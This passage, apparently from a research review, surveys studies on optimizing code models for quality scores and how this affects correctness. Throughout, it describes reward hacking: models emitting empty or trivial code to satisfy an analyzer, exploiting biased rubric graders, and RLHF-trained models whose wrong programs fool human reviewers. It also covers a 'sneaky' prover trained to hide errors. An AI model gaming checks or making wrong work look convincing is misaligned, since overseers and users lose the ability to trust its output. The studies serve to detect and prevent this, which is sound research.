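In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much optimizing for an imperfect score harms quality. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard of quality. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's preferences, then optimized a language model for the smaller models' scores. As optimization increased, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

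They measured optimization by a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which reflects how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. These curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets the early gain and β the later decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Because d grows slowly with n, the decline can take many more answers than the rise. If the curve peaked at 100 answers, it would return to zero at about five million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

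If the only problem were independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would never fall, just as correctness never falls in the harmless case. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs moving outside the range where the smaller models were reliable. Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails in the reward models they tested, and suspect that the errors depend on quality. The explanations are compatible, since unfamiliar outputs may be both overrated and bad.

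If the curves also apply to quality rubrics, some optimization may improve correctness before further optimization reduces it, and the rubric score won't show where correctness peaks. The decline should be milder with a better grader, since larger reward models had a smaller β. However, Gao and colleagues studied general instructions and compared one reward model with another, so the size and position of the peak may not carry over to code and tests.

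Later work suggests the pattern extends beyond one training method. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits direct preference optimization and similar methods. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between a weak grader's scores and those of stronger judges in rubric-based training. However, when Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased a judge in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they saw no hacking in two of eight settings.

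Gao and colleagues found that more preference data led to better gold scores, but couldn't describe the relationship precisely. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the peak gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This square root is only 1.4 times as large for 300,000 comparisons as for 600. In some tests, the logarithm itself fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

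If the same holds for code, collecting more preferences will let developers apply somewhat stronger selection before it stops helping, but it won't remove a bias that the raters share. More comparisons make a reward model's scores match the preferences of its raters, whether people or models, more closely. If those raters choose tidy but incorrect code over messy code that works, the reward model will learn to score it higher too.

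## What happens to correctness when models are optimized for quality scores

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found that optimizing a model for a quality score can raise correctness, lower it or leave it unchanged. The results depend heavily on whether the model also had to pass tests.

### Rewarding quality alone

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, introduced REAL, a reinforcement learning method that rewards programs for satisfying a static analyzer and for passing tests. They included the tests because in early runs that used only the analyzer, the model learned to write empty code or only comments, which gave the analyzer nothing to flag.

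Yao and colleagues then compared rewards on three sizes of the model Qwen2.5-Coder. One comparison used 519 held-out programming problems. A program counted as clean if MyPy, which checks how Python code uses data types, reported nothing. MyPy flags missing type labels, such as the `int` in `year: int`, but also likely bugs, such as dividing text by a number. Each cell of the table gives the share of programs that passed all their tests, then the share that were clean.

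| Reward | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 20% / 22% | 50% / 14% | 59% / 16% |
| Quality only | 4% / 100% | 47% / 94% | 56% / 94% |
| Tests only | 25% / 17% | 56% / 15% | 67% / 15% |
| Quality and tests | 31% / 96% | 55% / 93% | 67% / 92% |

With the quality-only reward, the smallest model lost more than three quarters of its correct programs. The largest lost only 13 of 519, a drop that could be due to chance. The larger models could probably satisfy MyPy by adding type annotations to programs they would have written anyway, while for the smallest, writing trivial programs may have been an easier way to satisfy it. On two sets of security tasks, the quality-only reward lowered correctness in five of six comparisons.

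The results for the largest model also help show how closely quality and correctness are linked within a single model, which the studies of AI-written code left open. For this model and this analyzer, improving one did almost nothing for the other. Training on tests raised correctness by about 8 points but left the share of clean programs almost unchanged, while training for clean code raised that share from 16% to 94% and hardly affected correctness.

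### A Pylint reward that sometimes beat tests

Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, had more success with a reward that ignores tests. They trained four models on 1,438 hard programming problems, with a different reward in each run. One reward was the program's Pylint score, and another was the share of tests it passed. The table shows their average results on HumanEval, HumanEval+, MBPP, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench.

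| Model | Before training | Pylint reward | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 71.1% | 70.0% | 72.6% |
| Seed-Coder | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.1% |
| DiffuCoder | 53.9% | 55.5% | 52.2% |
| Dream-Coder | 58.8% | 61.4% | 59.4% |

The Pylint reward beat the test reward on three of the four models, but the gains were small and each training run used the same random seed. Seed-Coder's two results are practically tied. On Qwen2.5-Coder, the Pylint reward lowered the HumanEval+ score from 84.1% to 78.7%, a loss of 9 problems out of 164.

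A Pylint reward can help when all of a model's attempts at a problem fail the tests. The test reward is then the same for every attempt, so the training algorithm has no better answer to reinforce, but the Pylint scores will usually still differ. The Pylint reward also partly measured correctness, because Pylint detects some real errors, such as the use of a variable that doesn't exist, and by default one error lowers the score as much as five style warnings.

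Ouyang and colleagues don't report a collapse like the one in REAL. They gave Pylint scores only to answers containing syntactically valid Python code, which excluded empty answers but not trivial functions. Their training was also fairly short, so it may have ended before the score and correctness diverged, as they do in the over-optimization curves.

Training Qwen2.5-Coder with the Pylint reward gave worse results when the training problems were harder. The model scored 88.4% on HumanEval after training on easy problems, the same as before training, but 85.4% after training on hard ones. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that on hard problems, code that looks clean is more likely to be wrong. DiffuCoder didn't follow this pattern, so the explanation is uncertain.

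### Steering a model toward readable code

Developers can also push a model toward readable code without training it. In *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, Gao, He and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three models processing more and less readable versions of the same code. They used the differences to find a separate direction of change for comments, naming and cyclomatic complexity. They then added these directions to the models' activity at adjustable strengths.

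Stronger steering made the models better at recognizing readable code and more likely to write it, but lowered correctness. At the settings the researchers highlight as good compromises, correctness fell by 0.28% to 0.95%.

Their theory suggests why weak steering can improve readability with little loss of correctness. For small changes, the gain in readability grows in proportion to the change in the model's activity, while the loss of correctness grows with its square. Halving the change would halve the gain but cut the loss to a quarter. The theory assumes that steering affects correctness like random noise.

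The correctness figures also come from multiple-choice questions in which a model had to pick the right program from four. On these questions, steering made models slightly worse at recognizing correct code. Running the programs that steered models write would test correctness more directly.

### Rewarding quality and tests together

REAL's full reward is the average of the quality score and the share of tests passed, with a penalty for code that doesn't run. On the MyPy problems, training with this reward made over 90% of programs clean at every model size. Compared with training on tests alone, correctness was about the same for the two larger models and higher for the smallest.

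The security tasks involved more of a trade-off. Training on the quality score as well as the tests, rather than on tests alone, lowered correctness by 1 to 3 points in five of six comparisons and by 15 points in the other. But training on tests alone made security much worse. On a set of database tasks, the share of the largest model's programs with no detected vulnerability fell from 88% to 6%.

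The model can also learn the two parts of the reward at different speeds. In one example from REAL's training, a program had to search a database for items that met either of two conditions. The model first learned to protect the query from malicious input, but the query still required both conditions. It replaced "and" with "or" only later. If the developers had stopped training when the quality score levelled off, they would have kept a clean program that gave wrong answers.

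The weights in a combined reward also matter. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, used

reward = 0.2 × (format) + 0.3 × (tests passed) + 0.5 × (quality)

where each part runs from 0 to 1. A properly formatted program with perfect quality that fails every test gets 0.7. A program that passes every test with a quality score of 0.4 gets the same.

Robeyns and Aitchison compared this reward with one that left out quality. With the quality term, the share of tests passed rose from 57% to 69% for one model with 3 billion parameters and barely changed for another. It fell from 31% to 22% for a model with 1 billion parameters. The whole dataset had only 200 problems, so these differences are uncertain, but the smallest model again did worst.

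### Feeding warnings back to the model

A developer can also show a model the analyzer's warnings and ask it to revise its code. In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o on 470 Python tasks, using Pylint and the security analyzer Bandit. After up to ten rounds, the share of programs with readability warnings fell from over 80% to 11%, and the share with security warnings fell from over 40% to 13%. According to Kadam, correctness rose from 38.16% to 47.81%, or about 44 more tasks.

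The loop's rules could explain much of that rise. The loop always ranked a program that passed the tests above one that failed, regardless of their warnings, so a revision could replace a failing program with a passing one but never the reverse. If Blyth and colleagues measured correctness with the same tests, it could not have fallen. Ten rounds also gave the model ten more chances to solve each task, so some of the gain might have appeared even without the warnings.

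If both versions failed, the loop kept the one whose warnings were less serious. This can go wrong, as an example in the paper shows. The original function counted the rows in an SQLite table, and Bandit warned that an attacker might tamper with the query because the code inserted the table's name as text. GPT-4o put a question mark in place of the name and supplied the name separately, which is the standard protection for values, but SQLite doesn't allow this for table names. Blyth and colleagues count the warning as resolved, even though the new query fails every time and the function just catches the error, prints a message and returns nothing useful.

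### Ten techniques with equal budgets

Kadam gave ten techniques the same number of model calls, so that none had an advantage from making more attempts. The main comparison used Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Google's Gemma 4. Seven techniques relied on prompting, revision or selection. The other three added training, which Kadam applied only to the Gemma models.

One technique, a feedback loop like Blyth and colleagues', showed the model up to three warnings per round and kept a revision only if it had fewer warnings and passed the public tests (the examples in the task description). Another, best-of-four, discarded answers that failed the public tests and picked the remaining answer with the least serious warnings.

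The table gives results for a single attempt, then the loop, then best-of-four. The contests took place after July 1, 2026, by which time all four models had finished training. An LLM judge gave the ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | HumanEval+ | New contests | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 / 7.8 / 15.3 | 96.4% / 90.2% / 98.1% | 69.8% / 72.2% / 68.0% | 4.30 / 4.53 / 4.73 |
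| gpt-oss-120b | 29.2 / 11.3 / 21.8 | 81.3% / 84.9% / 84.9% | 21.9% / 22.7% / 25.3% | 3.55 / 3.75 / 3.92 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 / 10.2 / 19.2 | 96.1% / 86.1% / 94.0% | 27.7% / 28.5% / 29.1% | 3.74 / 3.94 / 4.48 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 28.9 / 10.8 / 20.7 | 89.2% / 84.1% / 86.4% | 23.0% / 22.3% / 24.1% | 3.96 / 3.84 / 4.27 |

Compared with a single attempt, the loop reduced maintainability issues by 61% to 64% on every model. It also lowered HumanEval+ scores by 5 to 10 points on three models, and raised the score only for gpt-oss-120b, which started lowest. The public tests didn't prevent these losses, because a revision can pass a few examples and still break a case that only the hidden tests cover. The same gap in the tests can let a model raise its quality score by deleting a necessary branch.

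The judge preferred the loop's code to code from a single attempt on three of the four models, but it preferred best-of-four code to the loop's on all four, even though best-of-four left about twice as many issues. A second judge, from another company, also rated the loop's code clearly lower than best-of-four on three models. Human raters saw no clear difference. Much of the loop's advantage was therefore limited to the kind of warnings the model had been instructed to fix.

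Most of the other techniques did no better than best-of-four on measures that best-of-four didn't use for ranking. With a single call, an instruction to write high-quality code increased the number of issues the analyzer found per 1,000 lines on every model.

Best-of-n selection also lowered correctness for both Gemma models. As the number of answers to choose from increased, the selected code had fewer issues but lower HumanEval+ scores. This resembles an over-optimization curve, but the evidence comes from the same benchmark as the loop's correctness losses.

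### Why HumanEval+ scores fell

Kadam considers two explanations for the HumanEval+ losses that would make them a poor guide to new tasks. First, the benchmark is older than the models, so they have probably seen its solutions in training. A model's first answer may then come partly from memory, and rewriting it could introduce mistakes. Second, there may be a ceiling effect, because a model that already solves 96% of the problems has few wrong answers left to fix and many correct ones that revision could break.

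Neither problem should affect the new contests, where no technique detectably changed any model's correctness. The margin of error was about 6 points, so a smaller loss could have gone unnoticed. Seven techniques had lowered Gemma 4 31B's HumanEval+ score by 7.7 to 11.1 points, and Kadam argues that losses that large would have been visible in the new contests.

This argument is weaker if revision breaks a fixed share of working programs. Gemma 4 31B lost about a tenth of its correct HumanEval+ answers in the loop. It solved only 28% of the contest problems, so losing a tenth of those would lower its score by less than 3 points, too little to detect there. The evidence from Claude Opus 5.5 is stronger because it solved far more contest problems. A loss proportional to the one on HumanEval+ would have been about 4.5 points, and the model's results roughly exclude a loss of more than 3.

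DeepSWE provides another check because its tasks, which involve changes to whole software projects, were written in 2026 and kept private until July. With the loop, Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 75% to 66%, more than the margin of error. Kadam also ran DeepSWE on nine other models. Across all thirteen models, the loop did worse than a single attempt for eleven, and the average drop was 2.5 points.

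The results suggest that the loop slightly lowers scores on new work, though the thirteen results aren't independent because the models all attempted the same 113 tasks. Warnings may not be the specific cause, because giving the models extracts from style guides and examples of secure code also lowered the scores of eleven models, by a similar amount on average. Extra demands of any kind may distract a model from the task.

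### Training on a combined reward

In Kadam's reinforcement learning experiment, a program earned the reward by passing its tests with no analyzer warnings. Kadam didn't try a quality-only reward, because REAL had already shown that such a reward could produce trivial code.

After training, the two Gemma models' code had about half as many maintainability issues as their single attempts before training, though the trained models also used best-of-four. Their scores on the new contests changed by less than half a point. On HumanEval+, the 31B model lost 7.7 points and the 26B model gained 3.7, which was within the margin of error. The judge's ratings were close to those for best-of-four without training.

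The combined reward therefore avoided a collapse, and any effect on new problems was too small to detect. The other two training methods, which taught the models to imitate or prefer clean programs that passed tests, both clearly lowered the 31B model's score on HumanEval+, but neither clearly changed the 26B model's.

### Which rules help

Some rules are easier than others to satisfy without breaking the program. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran a security analyzer after each line that a model wrote. When a rule raised an alert, they removed the code that triggered it, told the model what was wrong and let it continue. On tasks chosen because they tend to trigger alerts, one version of this method raised the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's programs that both worked and were secure from 52.5% to 64.4%.

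Rules with a local fix helped most. For example, following the rule to replace an unsafe tool for reading XML files with a safer one did more good than harm on two of the three models. When a fix required reorganizing the code, the two Qwen2.5 models often broke the program.

Rules did the most damage when they contradicted the task. Some tasks required a server to accept connections from other machines, but one rule warned against the setting that allows this. The models followed the rule in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt told them to put the task first. The resulting servers were unreachable and failed their tests. Attacks on them also failed, so a security score that ignored the tests would have improved.

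This distinction may explain why the larger REAL models could pass MyPy's checks with little loss of correctness. Adding a type annotation is a local fix that rarely changes what a program does, whereas meeting a complexity limit can require rewriting the program's logic.

The gains in the other experiments are harder to attribute to particular rules. Ouyang and colleagues' reward combined warnings about style and likely bugs in one score. Blyth and colleagues gave a Pylint error the same weight as a missing docstring, and their prompt let the model edit any part of the program while fixing a warning. Neither result shows that better style made code more correct. To find out, researchers could train one model on the style rules alone and another on the rules for likely bugs.

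### Test gates and held-out measures

The usual protection against trivial code is a test gate, like the one in Kadam's combined reward. REAL's averaged reward protects less, because an empty program that fails every test can still get half the maximum. REAL still avoided a collapse, presumably because programs that were both clean and correct received twice as much reward.

Developers also need held-out measures to tell whether an improvement is real. Lunghi and colleagues found that methods guided by an analyzer produced significantly more working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons, but a separate measure of security confirmed only 2 of the 12 gains. Kadam cites another study in which human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had satisfied an analyzer.

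Measures not used in training sometimes also show a gain in quality. Robeyns and Aitchison showed people pairs of programs from models trained with and without the quality reward, without saying which was which. People thought the program from the quality-trained model was better in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. They judged only quality, so this doesn't show whether the programs worked.

Only 70 of the 628 studies in Kadam's review measured any aspect of quality besides the one they were trying to improve. The review also lists 561 results in which a technique improved the aspect it targeted. Correctness rose in 257 of these, but for 161 the studies didn't report correctness.

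Requiring programs to pass tests protects correctness only to the extent that the tests catch wrong programs. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) ran programs that had passed a task's tests and compared their behavior with that of a known correct solution. Test suites in benchmarks and in public training data accepted some wrong programs, and other audits from 2026 found similar problems. More capable models found these gaps more often, so tests that are good enough for one model may not be good enough for a more capable one. Using AI models to write better tests helps only if someone checks the new tests, because many of them rejected correct programs.

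For the same reason, the Qwen Team (2026) argues in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed reward will keep working as models improve, and that developers have to keep updating their checks. The team also removed training tasks whose instructions were unclear or didn't match the tests. Models trained on the remaining tasks did better on two of three benchmarks and about the same on the third.

Held-out tests can have the same gaps as the tests used in training. If both sets check a leap-year function only on recent years, a model that learns to drop the century rule will pass both.

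## Whether training makes wrong code more convincing

A person who reads a program may catch an error that the tests miss. Training could make that harder if the errors that remain are the ones people tend to overlook. To find out, researchers need to show people wrong programs that a model wrote before and after training, and compare how many they approve from each set. Only one published experiment seems to have done this with code.

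### A reward for passing two easy tests

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward imitates people's judgments. They first fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-7B on solutions from APPS, a benchmark of algorithmic problems with about 34 tests each.

Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of code to train a reward model, so they needed an automatic substitute for a human rater. In a pilot study, programmers mostly judged a program by running a few simple tests on it, 2.4 on average. The researchers therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated at 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. Results on the full set of tests correlated with people's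 verdicts at only 0.49.

Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model had written for 250 problems, some before the training and some after. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know which version of the model had written a program.

The students approved 14.3 percentage points more of the model's programs after it was trained, but the share of programs that were correct barely changed. The share of the students' verdicts that were wrong rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, the students approved 29.6% of the programs before training and 47.9% after.

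These figures show where the extra approvals went. Let *a* be the rise in the share of programs that were wrong but approved, and *b* the rise in the share that were right but rejected. If correctness didn't change at all, then

approvals: a − b = 14.3

wrong verdicts: a + b = 14.4

so *a* is about 14.4 and *b* is close to 0. Practically all the extra approvals went to wrong programs.

Nine of the ten students made more mistakes on the trained model's programs than on the original model's. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. With only ten students, the average increase just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), so the size of the effect is uncertain.

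### How the errors got past people

The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a student tried. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests a student wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's passed every test the student wrote and the original model's did not, even though the trained model's passed fewer of the APPS tests (26.8% against 58.3%).

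Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict people's tests, but a simpler process could produce the same result. Suppose a model writes 100 leap-year functions, of which 40 are right, 30 fail on non-century years such as 2024, and 30 fail only on century years. A reviewer tests each function on 2023 and 2024 and approves it if it gets both right. The table shows two ways that rewarding the model for passing those two tests could change the 100 functions.

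| | Right | Wrong and approved | Wrong and rejected | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Obvious errors become right answers | 70 | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| Obvious errors become century errors | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100% |

The false approval rate doubles in both cases, but more wrong functions get through only in the last row. A rise in this rate can therefore be harmless. The experiment looks like the last row, since approvals rose and correctness didn't. A reward that doesn't penalize the errors the reviewer misses is enough to cause this, even if the model has no skill at deception.

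The trained model also avoided some mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity than the original model's, so the students found them harder to follow and relied more on their own tests.

Wen and colleagues tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. They adapted a method that detects deliberately sabotaged code almost perfectly, but on these programs it did little better than guessing.

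### What the experiment says about readability

When Wen and colleagues trained the model on all the APPS tests instead of the two easiest, correctness improved and the false approval rate rose much less. This check used 160 of the 250 problems. The result suggests that the weak reward caused most of the damage, and that reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably make errors harder to see.

The reward didn't include readability, and the code became less readable, so the experiment can't show what a readability reward would do, though it gives some reason for optimism. In one case, the original model's program was clearly structured, and people saw that it didn't handle one condition. They couldn't follow the trained model's tangled program, which passed all three tests they wrote. But the two programs also contained different errors (the original model's passed 58.1% of the APPS tests and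 the trained model's passed 32.6%), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of readability.

Training might make wrong code more convincing, because a flattering comment or longer variable names can make LLM judges more lenient toward it even without training to exploit this. Readable code might help careful reviewers find an error but reassure those who only skim it.

No study seems to have trained a model on a code-readability rubric and then measured how often people approved its wrong programs. Kadam describes Themis, a set of reward models that score code on criteria including readability and maintainability. But Kadam found no well-documented study that used such a model as a reward for reinforcement learning and then measured readability or maintainability with an independent tool.

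The nearest evidence on rewards that people's tastes can influence comes from text. In the other half of their experiment, Wen and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. One of the rewards came from a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena). The false approval rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, again with little change in correctness. The trained model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in a simulated marketplace, where training on human feedback increased evaluators' satisfaction but also led to more empty rhetoric and unverified claims.

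Approval can also rise for reasons unrelated to training. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 points and they left 22% fewer comments on specific lines, although the pull requests hadn't become smaller. Over the same period, approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell. A company that saw approvals rise after retraining its model couldn't tell whether the code had changed or the reviewers had become less strict. Wen and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by hiding which version had written each program.

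### Training for solutions that people can check

Developers could instead reward a model for making its work easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this with grade-school math problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They call a solution legible if a reader can follow it well enough to spot any error, a stricter standard than looking neat.

A model trained only to reach correct answers became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem several ways, and they eventually became almost unintelligible. As training continued, people given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. The reward depended only on the final answer, so it didn't encourage the model to keep its working readable. A reward based only on tests likewise doesn't encourage clear names or layout in a program.

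Kirchner and colleagues then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round had two steps:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practiced two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earned them for incorrect solutions that the verifier found convincing.

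The sneaky solutions gave the next verifier harder examples. Over successive rounds, the prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and the helpful solutions became more accurate. By the end, people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those of the original model, which solved far fewer problems.

When a model was trained in the sneaky role to produce hidden errors, its early solutions had several obvious mistakes. In later solutions, most steps were sound and only one was wrong, such as the step that turned a sentence into an equation. People became worse at spotting these errors, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the human study may have been flawed.

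The results depended heavily on how the prover was rewarded. One test rewarded it only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answers were correct. When the verifier was a thousandth of the prover's size, the prover's accuracy fell below 20% in the early rounds. Verifiers ten times larger withstood the same attack after the first round. Rewarding a model for convincing a weak verifier can therefore produce mostly wrong answers, but training the verifier better makes this much harder.

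They also tried a reward similar to a test gate, in which a helpful solution earned its convincingness score only if it was correct. This worked less well. They suspect that the two roles quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones by style and learned little about correctness. They may not have found the best settings for this reward. Still, a code grader could also learn to judge by style if the correct programs in its training data were the tidier ones.

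The version that worked best gave a fixed penalty to any solution that was less convincing than average. Among the more convincing solutions, being convincing raised a helpful solution's reward if the code was correct and lowered it if the code was wrong. A readability reward, by contrast, gives the same bonus for a clear docstring on a broken function as on a working one.

After training for legibility, the prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracies at about 60% for the prover and 80% for the correctness-only model. They tried to avoid the tax by training one model only to solve problems and another, the translator, to rewrite each solution in a form that is easy to check while keeping its answer.

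In Kim and Lee's experiment with a small model, the solver reached 57.0% accuracy and the translated solutions reached 56.9%. A single model trained in roughly the original way reached 22.3%. Kim and Lee note that this model couldn't reason before writing its proof, which might explain much of the gap. The translated solutions became shorter and more structured, but they didn't test whether people found them easier to check.

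For code, the equivalent would be to write a working program first and then rewrite it for readability. Checking the rewrite is harder than in math, where there is one final answer to compare, because the new program has to give the same output as the original on every valid input, including rare ones such as century years.

### Graders that give credit too easily

Rubrics are now a common source of rewards for tasks that have no tests. Mahmoud and colleagues used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, comparing a weak LLM grader (GPT-4o-mini) with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models that were not used in the training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the answers.

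Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the model's grader had newly marked as satisfied. The table shows the share of this new credit that all three outside judges rejected.

| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

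With the weak grader, most of the credit the model gained late in training was therefore false. The false share may have risen partly because the grader's random mistakes make up more of the new credit once the model stops improving. But the model's answers also got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, where its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

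The graders made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The strong grader made only about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, but the three kinds occurred in almost the same proportions.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested more directly whether graders check for the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted everything that satisfied it, leaving the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When they deleted generic statements instead, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. With either model as the grader, training raised the reward while scores from three stronger judges declined.

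In their remedy, the grader gives three separate scores: whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three. The full method raised accuracy on a set of medical research questions by 6 to 20 points over ordinary rubric training, but it also revised the rubric and added a quiz on the answer's content, so the credit rule may not account for all of the gain.

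Developers could easily run the deletion test on code. They could take a correct leap-year function, remove the century rule, and see whether the grader still marks "handles century years" as met. They could also run the edited function to confirm that it's wrong, which they can't do with a medical answer.

### A good grader with an incomplete rubric

A stronger grader didn't solve the whole problem. After Mahmoud and colleagues trained the medical model with the strong grader, the outside judges preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

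The judges also rated the answers on a 7-point scale. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% was for avoiding something or getting it right. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were false. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the model with GRPO, which may also have contributed. Kadam cites evidence that GRPO lengthens answers, especially incorrect ones.

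The imbalance could easily carry over to code. A rubric that rewards docstrings, type annotations and descriptive names also lists things to include. It's much easier to write "has a docstring" than to list every way a function could be wrong. The strong grader could apply such a rubric perfectly and still give full marks to the tidy leap-year function.

Other parts of the result are less likely to carry over. Code-quality rubrics often penalize length and complexity, so they might not produce the same bloat. Developers can also run code to check its correctness without relying on anyone's opinion. For fixing bugs in real projects, *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends using test results as the main reward and learned preferences only to supplement them. The judges in these studies were all AI models, so the results don't show how many of the false claims would have fooled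 a person.

How soon a model finds a shortcut may depend on how compatible the shortcut is with good work. Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a grader, such as a bonus for certain words or for self-praise, and recorded when the model began to exploit them. They compared that timing with how often the rewarded feature appeared in good and bad answers at the start of training. Self-praise was less common in good answers than in bad ones (an odds ratio of 0.53 on one dataset), and the model took 478 steps to exploit it. The favored words were about equally common in both (1.09), and the model exploited them after 116 steps.

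There were only six such cases, but the pattern was the same on both datasets. It suggests that a model could quickly learn to exploit a bonus for good comments or names, because writing them doesn't interfere with solving the task.

### Changing the rubric and stopping early

Training on a fixed rubric gives a model time to find a shortcut to satisfying each criterion. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) made this harder by ignoring a random part of the rubric, usually 30% or 50% of the criteria, at every training step. They scored all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable.

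Yang and colleagues trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics and had a stronger judge grade them on separate benchmarks. The table gives that judge's scores for the largest model.

| | Medicine, best score | Medicine, late average | Science, best score | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

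Dropout hardly changed the best score, so a developer who could tell when to stop training would gain little from it. It did slow the decline that followed. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with dropout. Each setting had only one training run.

Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which makes random dropping less effective. If three criteria all reward a tidy summary, dropping each independently with a probability of 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by grouping similar criteria and dropping them together. In a code rubric, "has a docstring", "explains its inputs" and "is well documented" would probably belong in one group.

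Dropout selects at random from the rubric's existing criteria, so it can't add new ones. If the rubric covers only names, comments and layout, wrong code can satisfy every criterion selected.

Knowing when to stop is harder, because the training score keeps rising after the answers have begun to get worse. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write ten answers to each prompt, and measure how probable it finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

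gap = (average log-probability without the rubric) − (average log-probability with it)

The gap is normally negative. It approaches zero as what the model writes without seeing the rubric becomes more like what it would write if it could see it. In all four main training runs, the gap correlated at 0.91 or higher with the outside judges' rubric scores, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak grader, developers tracking the gap would have had reason to stop training long before developers tracking the training score.

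But the signal measures only how well the model has learned the rubric. With the strong grader, the gap kept improving until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model. For code, the signal could show when a model stopped learning to write readable programs, but not when those programs started giving wrong answers.

### Models that side with the grader

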